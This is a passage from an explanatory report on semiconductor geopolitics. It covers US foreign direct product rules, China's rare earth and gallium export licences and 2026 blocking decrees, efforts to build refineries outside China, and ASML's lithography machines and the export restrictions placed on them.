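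TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users' requests, and the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence despite its low TPP. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

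### American parts and American tools

The de minimis rule exempts foreign-made goods with little controlled American content. American parts count as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for the destination. As Hamamoto explains, the limit is 25 per cent of the product's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. If a Japanese company builds a $10 million machine with $2 million of controlled American parts, the controlled share is 20 per cent, so the rule exempts a sale to China but not a sale to Iran.

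A manufacturer can stay under the limit on American content by replacing American parts, but this does not help against the foreign direct product rule. That rule has no percentage threshold and concerns how a product was made. A foreign-made product can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. A processor from a Taiwanese factory may contain nothing American, but the factory cannot make it without equipment based on American technology.

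The US has several foreign direct product rules, each limited to certain goods, destinations or buyers. The older ones mostly covered military and other sensitive technology. The first large commercial case was Huawei, which BIS had put on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei designed its own processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC judged that the chips' American content was below the 25 per cent limit and kept supplying them.

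In May 2020 BIS extended its jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so BIS removed the design condition in August. From then on, the rule covered a product meant for Huawei if it was the direct product of listed technology or software, or if a plant with the relevant equipment had made it. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business.

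The rule applied to far more than advanced chips. The American company Seagate kept selling hard disk drives made in Asia to Huawei after Seagate's two competitors had stopped, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. BIS has also applied the same method to Russia and to 28 Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing. Hamamoto counts eleven such rules in the current regulations.

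### The December 2024 extension to chipmaking machines

BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on American technology. The December 2024 rule created two new foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced machines going to China or another embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of equipment for 16 specially marked organisations on the Entity List.

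Both rules apply to a machine that merely contains a chip made with the relevant equipment. Suppose an American company licenses its technology to a toolmaker, which sells a tool to a chip factory in Taiwan. The factory makes a simple control chip, and a Korean company puts that chip into an etching machine. The machine may now need an American licence before it can be shipped to China, although neither the Korean company nor its Taiwanese supplier has sold anything American.

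BIS concluded from supply-chain data that nearly every chip factory has some equipment of this kind, so it treats even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. The exporter must then investigate before shipping. BIS also removed the de minimis allowance for covered machines that contain certain American-made chips.

BIS exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which narrows the practical reach of these controls. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from and where the company has its headquarters. Hamamoto warns that a Japanese manufacturer can lose the exemption by shipping from a subsidiary in Southeast Asia.

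### China's licensing law and the rare earth rules

China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 without announcing a ban. According to *Chained to China*, a chapter by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, the Chinese government learned from this episode that it needed a legal system to announce restrictions credibly and enforce them. China's Export Control Law of 2020 combined licences, checks on end users and provisions on conduct abroad in one system.

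MOFCOM first used its powers over trade between foreign countries in October 2025, as the law firm White & Case noted in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) closely resembles the American rules. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. They would also need one to export listed goods they had made from Chinese rare earths using Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. This second requirement is equivalent to the foreign direct product rule. The notice also covers re-exports of goods produced in China. MOFCOM has postponed it until January 2027.

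The 0.1 per cent threshold is 1/250th of the usual American one, although the American threshold for some chipmaking machines is now zero. A $50,000 magnet assembly would fall under the notice if it contained $50 worth of Chinese dysprosium or another listed metal.

The list consists of certain magnets, parts that contain them, and "targets", the blocks of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films on wafers. It does not include finished accelerators. But the notice comes with a model declaration for suppliers to warn customers that any product that can be used independently is controlled if its Chinese content exceeds 0.1 per cent. This wording could cover a whole chipmaking machine, so exporters cannot be sure which products the notice covers.

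MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, for buyers on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which those buyers hold at least half the shares. It would consider applications case by case if the goods were for:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment, test equipment or materials used to produce those chips
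- AI research with potential military uses

The Chinese government could thus use a metal worth a few dollars to decide which foreign companies may equip an advanced chip factory.

### The 2026 decrees and conflicting orders

Two Chinese decrees published in April 2026 concern companies that obey foreign restrictions. Decree 834, on supply-chain security, allows officials to investigate a foreign company that disrupts normal transactions with Chinese partners or discriminates against them, if the conduct causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. The penalties include bans on trade, limits on investment and the loss of residence permits, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers*. The law firm Debevoise warns in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) that the two decrees also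 expose companies to action over "discriminatory de-risking", such as moving purchases away from China.

Decree 835 targets the foreign laws themselves. Once the justice ministry designates a foreign measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and companies can sue for losses, and officials can freeze an offender's assets in China, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. The ministry has made few such designations. The first two, in May and August 2026, concerned European Union investigations into subsidies. Decree 834 is the more immediate risk for a supplier that cancels a delivery, because it requires no such designation.

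ASML could be unable to obey both the American and Chinese governments. It has sold hundreds of DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers, which need its engineers, software updates and spare parts to keep the machines running. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban ASML from servicing them. If ASML continued the work, it would violate American law and could lose access to American components. If it stopped, Chinese officials could investigate it under Decree 834 for disrupting normal transactions. If China's justice ministry had also designated the American law, ASML's customers could sue it under Decree 835. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk.

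BIS could release the company by granting a licence, or the Chinese authorities could do so by granting an exemption. But Decree 835 offers exemptions only to Chinese citizens and organisations. ASML's Chinese subsidiary could probably apply, but it is unclear whether its Dutch parent could.

### Does this reach breach sovereignty?

States normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do abroad. When a Korean company sells a machine to a Chinese one, neither the seller, the buyer nor the place of sale is American. Critics say that by forbidding the sale, the United States overrides the laws of both countries. America's allies have made this complaint too, and in 1996 the European Union adopted a law against complying with certain American sanctions.

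BIS replies that American technology links the machines to the United States, because they either come directly from that technology or contain a critical component that, in its words, "could not have been produced without" it. It also says it limits the rules to particular goods and buyers, and exempts governments that can impose their own controls. Without the rules, a supplier could escape the controls just by moving production abroad.

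This defence is much stronger for some products than for others. A processor made with American software and equipment has a substantial link to the United States, but an etching machine linked only by one control chip has a very weak one. If nearly every chip in the world counts as a link, the origin of the technology no longer distinguishes one machine from another. The case then depends on who the buyer is, which other governments regard as a matter for them to decide.

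The Chinese government has weakened its own objection by claiming jurisdiction over conduct abroad. Article 4 of Decree 835 covers foreign conduct that has an "appropriate connection" with China. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a CTILS commentary, notes that no earlier Chinese regulation of this kind had expressly claimed such jurisdiction. MOFCOM also defended its rare earth notice much as BIS defends its rules, saying that the goods had been reaching military users through foreign companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. The two governments now disagree mainly about which connections to a country justify jurisdiction over conduct abroad.

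No court is likely to settle whether the United States can legally extend its export controls abroad. China brought a complaint about the American chip controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to resolve national security questions. Companies comply mostly because of what they would lose by refusing. TSMC could have disputed BIS's authority over chips made in Taiwan, but it needed American equipment to run its factories.

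## China's control of mineral refining

TSMC cannot do without American equipment, including etching machines that need a protective coating made from yttrium, a rare earth. China has almost all of the world's capacity for refining yttrium. Since 2023, China's commerce ministry has introduced export licences for yttrium and more than a dozen other minerals. By November 2026, yttrium oxide cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China. Shortages have interrupted production at carmakers and coating firms, but there are no reports of a chip factory stopping for lack of a Chinese mineral.

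### Where the minerals go

| Material | Main uses in the chain | Do leading-edge processors need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Wafers | Yes, in a very pure form |
| Tungsten | Electrical contacts inside chips | Yes |
| Germanium | Transistor layers, optical fibre, infrared lenses | Yes, in small amounts |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | Only in the machines that make them |
| Magnet metals (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium, terbium) | Motors in chipmaking machines and disk drives | Only in the machines that make them |
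| Graphite | Backup batteries, parts of crystal-growing furnaces | Only in the furnaces |
| Gallium | Radio, power and optical chips, military radar | No |
| Indium | Lasers for optical links | No |

An accelerator's processor is mostly silicon. To speed up some of its transistors, chipmakers grow thin layers of silicon-germanium on the silicon, using a gas called germane. They fill the smallest contacts with tungsten, deposited from another gas, tungsten hexafluoride. AI demand had made that gas scarce by mid-2026, according to *AI specialty gas tightness drives China's best-performing A-Share in H1* (Cao, 2026).

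Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines. These machines carve wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the machines' parts. Particles that flake off can ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide or similar compounds.

Gallium has the most concentrated supply of all these minerals, but it matters least to the processor. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), 73 per cent of the gallium used in the United States goes into integrated circuits and 26 per cent into devices such as lasers and LEDs. Those circuits are mostly radio and power chips, which have no effective substitute in many military uses. A data centre may have gallium in its power supplies and short optical links, while longer links use lasers made from indium phosphide. China refined 760 of the world's roughly 1,100 tonnes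 of indium in 2025 (USGS, *Indium*, 2026). Akimitsu counts gallium among the inputs to the chips themselves, which is true of radar chips but overstates the exposure of accelerators.

Germanium is also used mainly in other industries. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, ranks fibre optics and infrared optics as the element's largest uses in the United States, ahead of semiconductors and solar cells.

China also dominates the smelting of silicon metal, but this gives it little control over the chip supply. Wafer makers need much purer silicon, which they buy mainly from German, American and Japanese companies, and any country with quartz and cheap electricity can smelt the metal.

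### From the ground to the refinery

Akimitsu compares three stages for each mineral: the ore still in the ground that miners could profitably extract, the ore they do extract, and the refined product. The table gives the leading country's share at each stage.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China 52% | China 69% | China 90% |
| Cobalt | Congo 50% | Congo 73% | China 79% |
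| Graphite | China 32% | China 78% | China 93% |
| Copper | Chile 18% | Chile 23% | China 48% |

Ore can be shipped, so a refinery does not have to be near a mine. Mountain Pass in California, the main American rare earth mine, shipped 98 per cent of its 2019 output to China because it could not process the material itself, the USCC reports. Rare earths are particularly hard to refine because they occur mixed together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates the elements slightly further.

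Geology matters more for the heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, estimates that most of the world's yttrium ore comes from China and Myanmar. But Myanmar's ore has long gone to China. The consultancy CRU puts China's share of heavy rare earth separation at about 99 per cent, according to Wang (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha.

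Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. An alumina plant dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, filters out the solids and lets the alumina crystallise. The gallium stays in the liquid and builds up because the plant reuses the liquid. A recovery unit can then extract it, usually with a resin that binds gallium. World gallium output in 2025 was about 900 tonnes, the amount contained in about 18 million tonnes of bauxite. Akimitsu notes that Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of its gallium. They would need to add recovery units to do so, but would not need new mines or refineries.

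### How China came to dominate

The United States led the world in rare earths until the 1990s, when environmental concerns and rising costs pushed the industry abroad, according to Voice of America's *US races to build rare earth supply chain as China tightens controls* (2026). Separation produces acidic and sometimes radioactive waste, and Chinese plants had looser rules, subsidies and cheap credit. According to the USCC, the Chinese government also set up 38 mineral-processing schools, restricted exports of separation technology and cut the number of rare earth producers from more than 100 to six by 2016. This consolidation reduced smuggling and increased control over prices.

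Low prices then forced many of the remaining rivals to stop production. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, after cheaper Chinese gallium came onto the market. The price of cobalt fell from $40 to $15 a pound between 2022 and 2023, and the only American cobalt mine closed. The USCC blames competition from Chinese producers, although weak demand from battery makers probably contributed.

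This history still discourages investors, because Chinese producers could undercut a new plant in the same way. Schnebele estimates that they could make 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year, nearly twice what they produced in 2025.

### The 2010 cutoff to Japan

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the boat's captain. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped. At the time, Japan bought more than 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. Japan released the captain within days of the first press reports of the halt, which was too soon for many factories to have run out, so if the halt influenced the decision, it was because Japan feared what would come next.

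The episode led Japan to reduce its dependence on China over the following years. The Japanese government put together a 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) package for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. In 2011 the trading house Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Australia and separates the ore in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare earth supply has since fallen from 92 per cent to about 60 per cent.

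That took about fifteen years, and it helped least with the heavy rare earths. Sojitz began importing dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia only in October 2025, and it expects no yttrium from there before the second half of 2027.

### Gallium and germanium since 2023

China's commerce ministry began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, after the American chip controls of October 2022. Tolcin reports that China's exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. The average European price of the metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

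The price of gallium rose even inside China, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, although one would expect export limits to lower the domestic price by leaving more metal in the country. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) attributes the rise partly to foreign buyers' concern about future supply.

China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban the following November. The ban affected the two metals differently. American imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes, but imports of germanium dioxide, which come mainly from Belgium and Canada, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, so total germanium imports fell by only a quarter. Gallium imports more than doubled, from 11 to 25 tonnes, at an average price about 30 per cent higher. American companies consumed as much gallium as in the previous year.

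Schnebele does not trace the extra gallium to its source. In the years before the ban, Canada, Japan and Germany together supplied about two thirds of American imports, although Japan made only about 3 tonnes of new gallium a year and Canada and Germany made none. They must have been selling recycled metal or metal that had come from China. The same routes were available after the ban, which is hard to enforce against one country while others can buy the metal and resell it.

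The broader licensing system has probably raised prices more than the ban did. In September 2026, ten months after China suspended the ban, the two metals cost 9 to 10 times as much as in 2023, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). Demand is also rising, partly because of AI data centres and fibre networks. MOFCOM can also stop sales to a country without announcing a ban. Chinese gallium exports to Japan resumed only after a four-month halt, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (June 2026).

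### The rare earth licences of April 2025

In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, MOFCOM required licences for dysprosium, gadolinium, lutetium, samarium, scandium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain some of them. It later suspended other controls but kept these. The table compares prices outside and inside China in the autumn of 2026. The first four ratios come from Wang, who cites Bloomberg, and the tungsten ratio comes from Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China’s*. The last ratio compares the European price with the Chinese export price, using figures from Shanghai Metals Market's *South American Legislation Reshapes Supply, Europe Accelerates Magnet Delivery and Military-Civil Separation*.

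| Material | Licences since | Price outside China as a multiple of the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | April 2025 | 125 |
| Dysprosium | April 2025 | 20 |
| Gallium | August 2023 | 12 |
| Terbium | April 2025 | 8 |
| Tungsten (ammonium paratungstate) | February 2025 | 3.7 |
| Neodymium-praseodymium oxide | None | About 1 |

China also dominates the refining of neodymium and praseodymium, but it does not require licences for the oxide, and Europeans pay about the Chinese export price. So refining dominance alone does not explain the price gaps.

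The licences only partly explain the split in prices. From January 2027 the US Department of Defense cannot buy the main types of rare earth magnet if they contain Chinese material. American buyers were paying extra for dysprosium and terbium before the deadline, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). The same purchasing rules cover tungsten, whose prices did not split until April 2026, more than a year after licensing began.

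China's yttrium exports show how MOFCOM treats different customers. China sent the United States 333 tonnes in the eight months before it imposed export controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026). Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026) shows that other buyers did better at first and that China's total yttrium exports were nearly back to normal by the end of 2025. But in January 2026, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister spoke about a possible emergency over Taiwan.

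Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought what it could from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes. The head of Aclara, a mining company, told Bloomberg that the yttrium on sale outside China was probably stock from before the controls, which would mean that supplies from these other countries will run out.

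Resale is riskier than it was for gallium. Applicants for a Chinese licence must name the final user, and Wang reports that some Chinese suppliers hold back even licensed shipments in case a customer resells them to a buyer MOFCOM would refuse.

### Which factories stopped

The shortage of Chinese rare earths affected carmakers first. Ford had to halt some American production in 2025 after running out, according to RMF24's *Bogactwo w chińskich rękach. USA będą zależne od dostaw jeszcze długo*, a Polish report based on Reuters. By February 2026, two North American firms that coat engine parts with yttrium had paused production, and one was turning away smaller customers to protect its supply to engine makers. A third firm in that supply chain had stopped selling products containing yttrium oxide, but jet engine output had not fallen.

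Chipmakers have complained of delays and higher costs. In *The world is running out of yttrium*, Jacobs reports that one industry executive rated the shortage "a nine out of ten". American chipmakers also waited months for licences to buy scandium, which they use in radio components for 5G phones and base stations. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in February that their scandium stocks would last months rather than years. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected, and AGC, which uses yttrium to coat parts for chipmaking machines, had reported no major disruption, according to Skillings.

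The companies between the refinery and the chip factories each hold some stock, which has helped protect the factories from shortages. Suppliers that ration also tend to favour their largest customers. Chipmakers need such small amounts that they can pay almost any price. At $1,150 a kilogram, the recent European price, all the yttrium oxide Japan imported in nine months would cost about $340 million, and chipmakers need only part of it. But nobody outside the Japanese government knows how large Japan's reserve is, so it is unclear how long this protection would last if supplies stopped.

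The shortage has also hurt a supplier to China's own chip industry. Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell that to Chinese toolmakers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026, but by August it had no material to spare for China. Wu (2026) reports in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* that Nikkei's analysts suspect Beijing's strategy is to sell finished parts while withholding the raw material, so that foreign manufacturers lose ground to Chinese ones.

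### Building refineries elsewhere

American policy has concentrated on one company. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for 15 per cent of MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. It also promised to buy everything the company's second magnet plant makes for ten years, and guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, about $22 more than the Chinese price at the time. The price guarantee protects MP from the kind of price war that closed gallium plants in Europe.

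Other federal support for rare earths and magnets, excluding shares in companies, came to $7.6 billion between the start of 2025 and June 2026, more than four times the total for the previous five years. In February 2026 the government also began Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile that should hold 60 days' supply of minerals such as gallium and cobalt. Officials admitted in April that they would have to buy some of the stockpile from China at first, according to Guancha's *“明年摆脱中国稀土”！美政府砸了数百亿，美企：我们做不到* (2026).

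The money has increased American production. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that US output of separated rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025, and in September 2026 MP began delivering magnets to General Motors. But most of the new supply is light rare earths. By that autumn, these were oversupplied outside China and their price had fallen below the Pentagon's floor, while the price of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, was reaching new highs.

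The table lists some of the projects outside China, most of which have yet to produce anything.

| Project | Product | Planned scale | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo, Estonia | Magnets | 2,000 tonnes a year, later 5,000 | Shipping since 2026 |
| Titan Mining, New York | Germanium | 2.5 to 3 tonnes | End of 2026 |
| Lofdal, Namibia | Dysprosium and terbium | 117 and 17.5 tonnes a year | 2027–28, if approved |
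| Caremag, France | Heavy rare earths | From 2,000 tonnes of old magnets and 5,000 tonnes of ore a year | 2027–28 |
| METLEN, Greece | Gallium | 50 tonnes a year | 2028 |
| Lynas, Malaysia | Yttrium | Not stated | 2028 |

Shin-Etsu also plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a Japanese refinery for 16 rare earths, including yttrium. In November 2026 USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado.

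Delays are common. The refining company Ucore planned to start production in 2025 but now expects partial production in 2027 at the earliest. ReElement, which wants to separate minerals with a technique from the drug industry, stopped pursuing an $80 million Pentagon loan after struggling to satisfy the lender's checks.

Recycling will add little to supply for some time. Akimitsu reports that less than 5 per cent of magnets are now collected at the end of their lives. Apple has agreed to buy $500 million worth of recycled magnets from MP, and one analyst told Voice of America that the United States aims to meet 20 per cent of demand from recycling by 2030.

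### Can the United States catch up in ten months?

On 17 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths "within 10 months" and would then have everything it needed (McLaughlin, 2026, *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months*). He had made a similar promise in October 2025, saying that in "about a year" Americans would have so much that they would not know what to do with it (Briefs, *U.S. cuts deals to break China's rare earth monopoly*), but that year has passed. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, estimates that self-sufficiency in magnets will take six to eighteen months.

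The claim that the United States can catch up with China is not credible if catching up means matching China's output. American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, 12 per cent more than the year before, while China's quota was 270,000 tonnes. At that growth rate the United States would need about fifteen years to reach China's present level, and refining is harder than mining.

Meeting America's own needs is a more reasonable goal, but ten months is far too short. The forecaster Benchmark Mineral Intelligence calculates that the country now covers 42 per cent of its demand for the two most widely used rare earths and will still import nearly a quarter of what it needs in five years. Domestic supply of heavy rare earths will fall short of demand even in 2031. The gap is much larger for magnets. Scheyder and Renshaw cite figures showing that American factories should be able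 to make 5,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, while demand was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025. Analysts generally expect that building a supply chain largely independent of China will take five to ten years.

Gallium will take as long, although the chemistry is easier. S&P Global expects plants outside China to have 20 tonnes of capacity by the end of 2026, about 3 per cent of what users outside China need. If eight announced projects all open, capacity would reach 386 tonnes by 2030, but those users would still depend on China for 65 per cent of their supply.

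Even this partial recovery would greatly weaken China's threat. With the earlier formula for poor substitutes (s = 2), a complete Chinese cutoff would multiply the effective price of gallium outside China by about 35 at the end of 2026 but only about 3 in 2030.

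## Chipmaking machines and their servicing

China refines the yttrium that protects etching machines, but its chipmakers buy most of their machines abroad. In 2024 they spent $38 billion on products and services from five American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee, a body of the US Congress, wants much tighter controls, but the toolmakers supplied the sales figures. Unlike a buyer of gallium, the owner of a lithography machine needs the maker's support for as long as the machine runs.

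### What EUV does that DUV cannot

A lithography machine shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the photoresist coating the wafer. The light changes the photoresist chemically, so a developing liquid removes only part of it and leaves the pattern for etching.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The standard formula is

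half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k covers the resist and the rest of the process. In a single exposure, k cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and keep a layer of pure water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can reach a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, can reach about 10. (The name of a chip generation, such as "7 nanometres", no longer corresponds to any length on the chip.)

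A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by "multipatterning". In the simplest version, it prints every second line, then the lines in between. Each extra exposure requires more coating, etching and measuring, and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Too large a misalignment, or "overlay" error, ruins the chip. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that China's 7-nanometre chips are made with ASML DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions.

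The losses compound with each pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip has ten fine layers, that EUV prints each layer in one pass and DUV in four, and that every pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips. Then 90 per cent of the chips survive with EUV (0.99^10) and 67 per cent with DUV (0.99^40). The DUV factory needs four times as many passes per wafer, but about 5.4 times as many per working chip. If each pass ruins 2 per cent, the yields are 82 and 45 per cent, and the DUV factory needs 7.3 times as many passes per working chip. An EUV pass costs more than a DUV pass, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in passes.

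### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Trumpf, a German company, makes the laser. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) says that a mirror enlarged to the size of Germany would deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre.

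ASML depends on these suppliers as heavily as chipmakers depend on ASML. It has told investors that without Zeiss's optics it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". It owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them, and its contracts stop core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Cymer's location in the United States also gives the US government direct legal leverage over EUV machines.

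A rival with all the parts would still have to make them work together. Heat from the laser and vibration from the fast-moving mask can disturb components that must stay within less than an atom's width of their position. Gilli and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge needed to prevent this is unwritten and spread across ASML and about 5,000 suppliers. ASML joined an American research consortium on EUV in 1999, and chipmakers first used its EUV machines for commercial production in 2019. Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in the company to keep development going. Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market. A standard EUV machine now costs about $180 million, and the newest type costs about $380 million.

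### The other machines a factory needs

ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron together hold an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The table shows where Chinese toolmakers have begun to replace them, using Chinese industry association figures from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| Task | Leading foreign makers | Chinese makers' share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
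|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older chips | 18% |
| Etching and depositing thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Over 40% |
| Measurement | KLA | 25% |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron | Not stated |
| All equipment | | 35% |

American companies held most of the market for deposition, etching and process control machines in 2023, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. But the Japanese company Tokyo Electron sells competing machines for several of these tasks, so American export controls on such machines work poorly unless Japan adopts similar ones.

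Japan's position is strongest around EUV. Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for machines that coat and develop EUV resist, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. Japanese companies also make most of the resists and most of the blank plates for the masks, with Hoya and AGC the leading plate makers. Chemists tune each resist to the EUV machine, so a country that built its own machine would still have to develop matching materials.

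### The restrictions from 2019 to 2024

The first restriction was informal. A Chinese chipmaker had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked the export at the last minute under heavy American pressure. No EUV machine has legally entered China since.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks the first EUV export to China |
| December 2020 | United States | Puts SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial only for equipment uniquely needed for chips of 10 nanometres or smaller |
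| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for equipment used only for advanced chips, and for American support to factories that make them |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 categories of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's best immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires licences for older immersion machines (NXT:1970i and 1980i) going to advanced Chinese factories |
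| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its jurisdiction to more foreign-made machines, but exempts Japan and the Netherlands |

American officials had been asking for limits on DUV machines for months before reports of a deal with the Netherlands and Japan appeared in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The Japanese rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules followed almost a year after the American ones.

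The allied rules were also narrower. Japan and the Netherlands mainly controlled particular machines, whereas the United States also restricted nearly everything its companies sold to particular factories. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies on US restricted lists fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

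The American rules had gaps too. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110, probably for equipment used to make older chips, and denied 22. According to Chinese customs data, direct imports of American equipment fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* finds that American companies remain a vital source of advanced tools for China.

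The NXT:1980i was the most important exception. It can make 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning, but a Chinese factory that officially made older chips could still buy one. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. A sale to one Chinese factory can help another, since companies can move or share machines. The House committee therefore wants to ban sales to the whole country.

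### How many machines China bought

China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The total may be much higher, because ASML's sales to China, including services, were nearly $12 billion in 2024 alone, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

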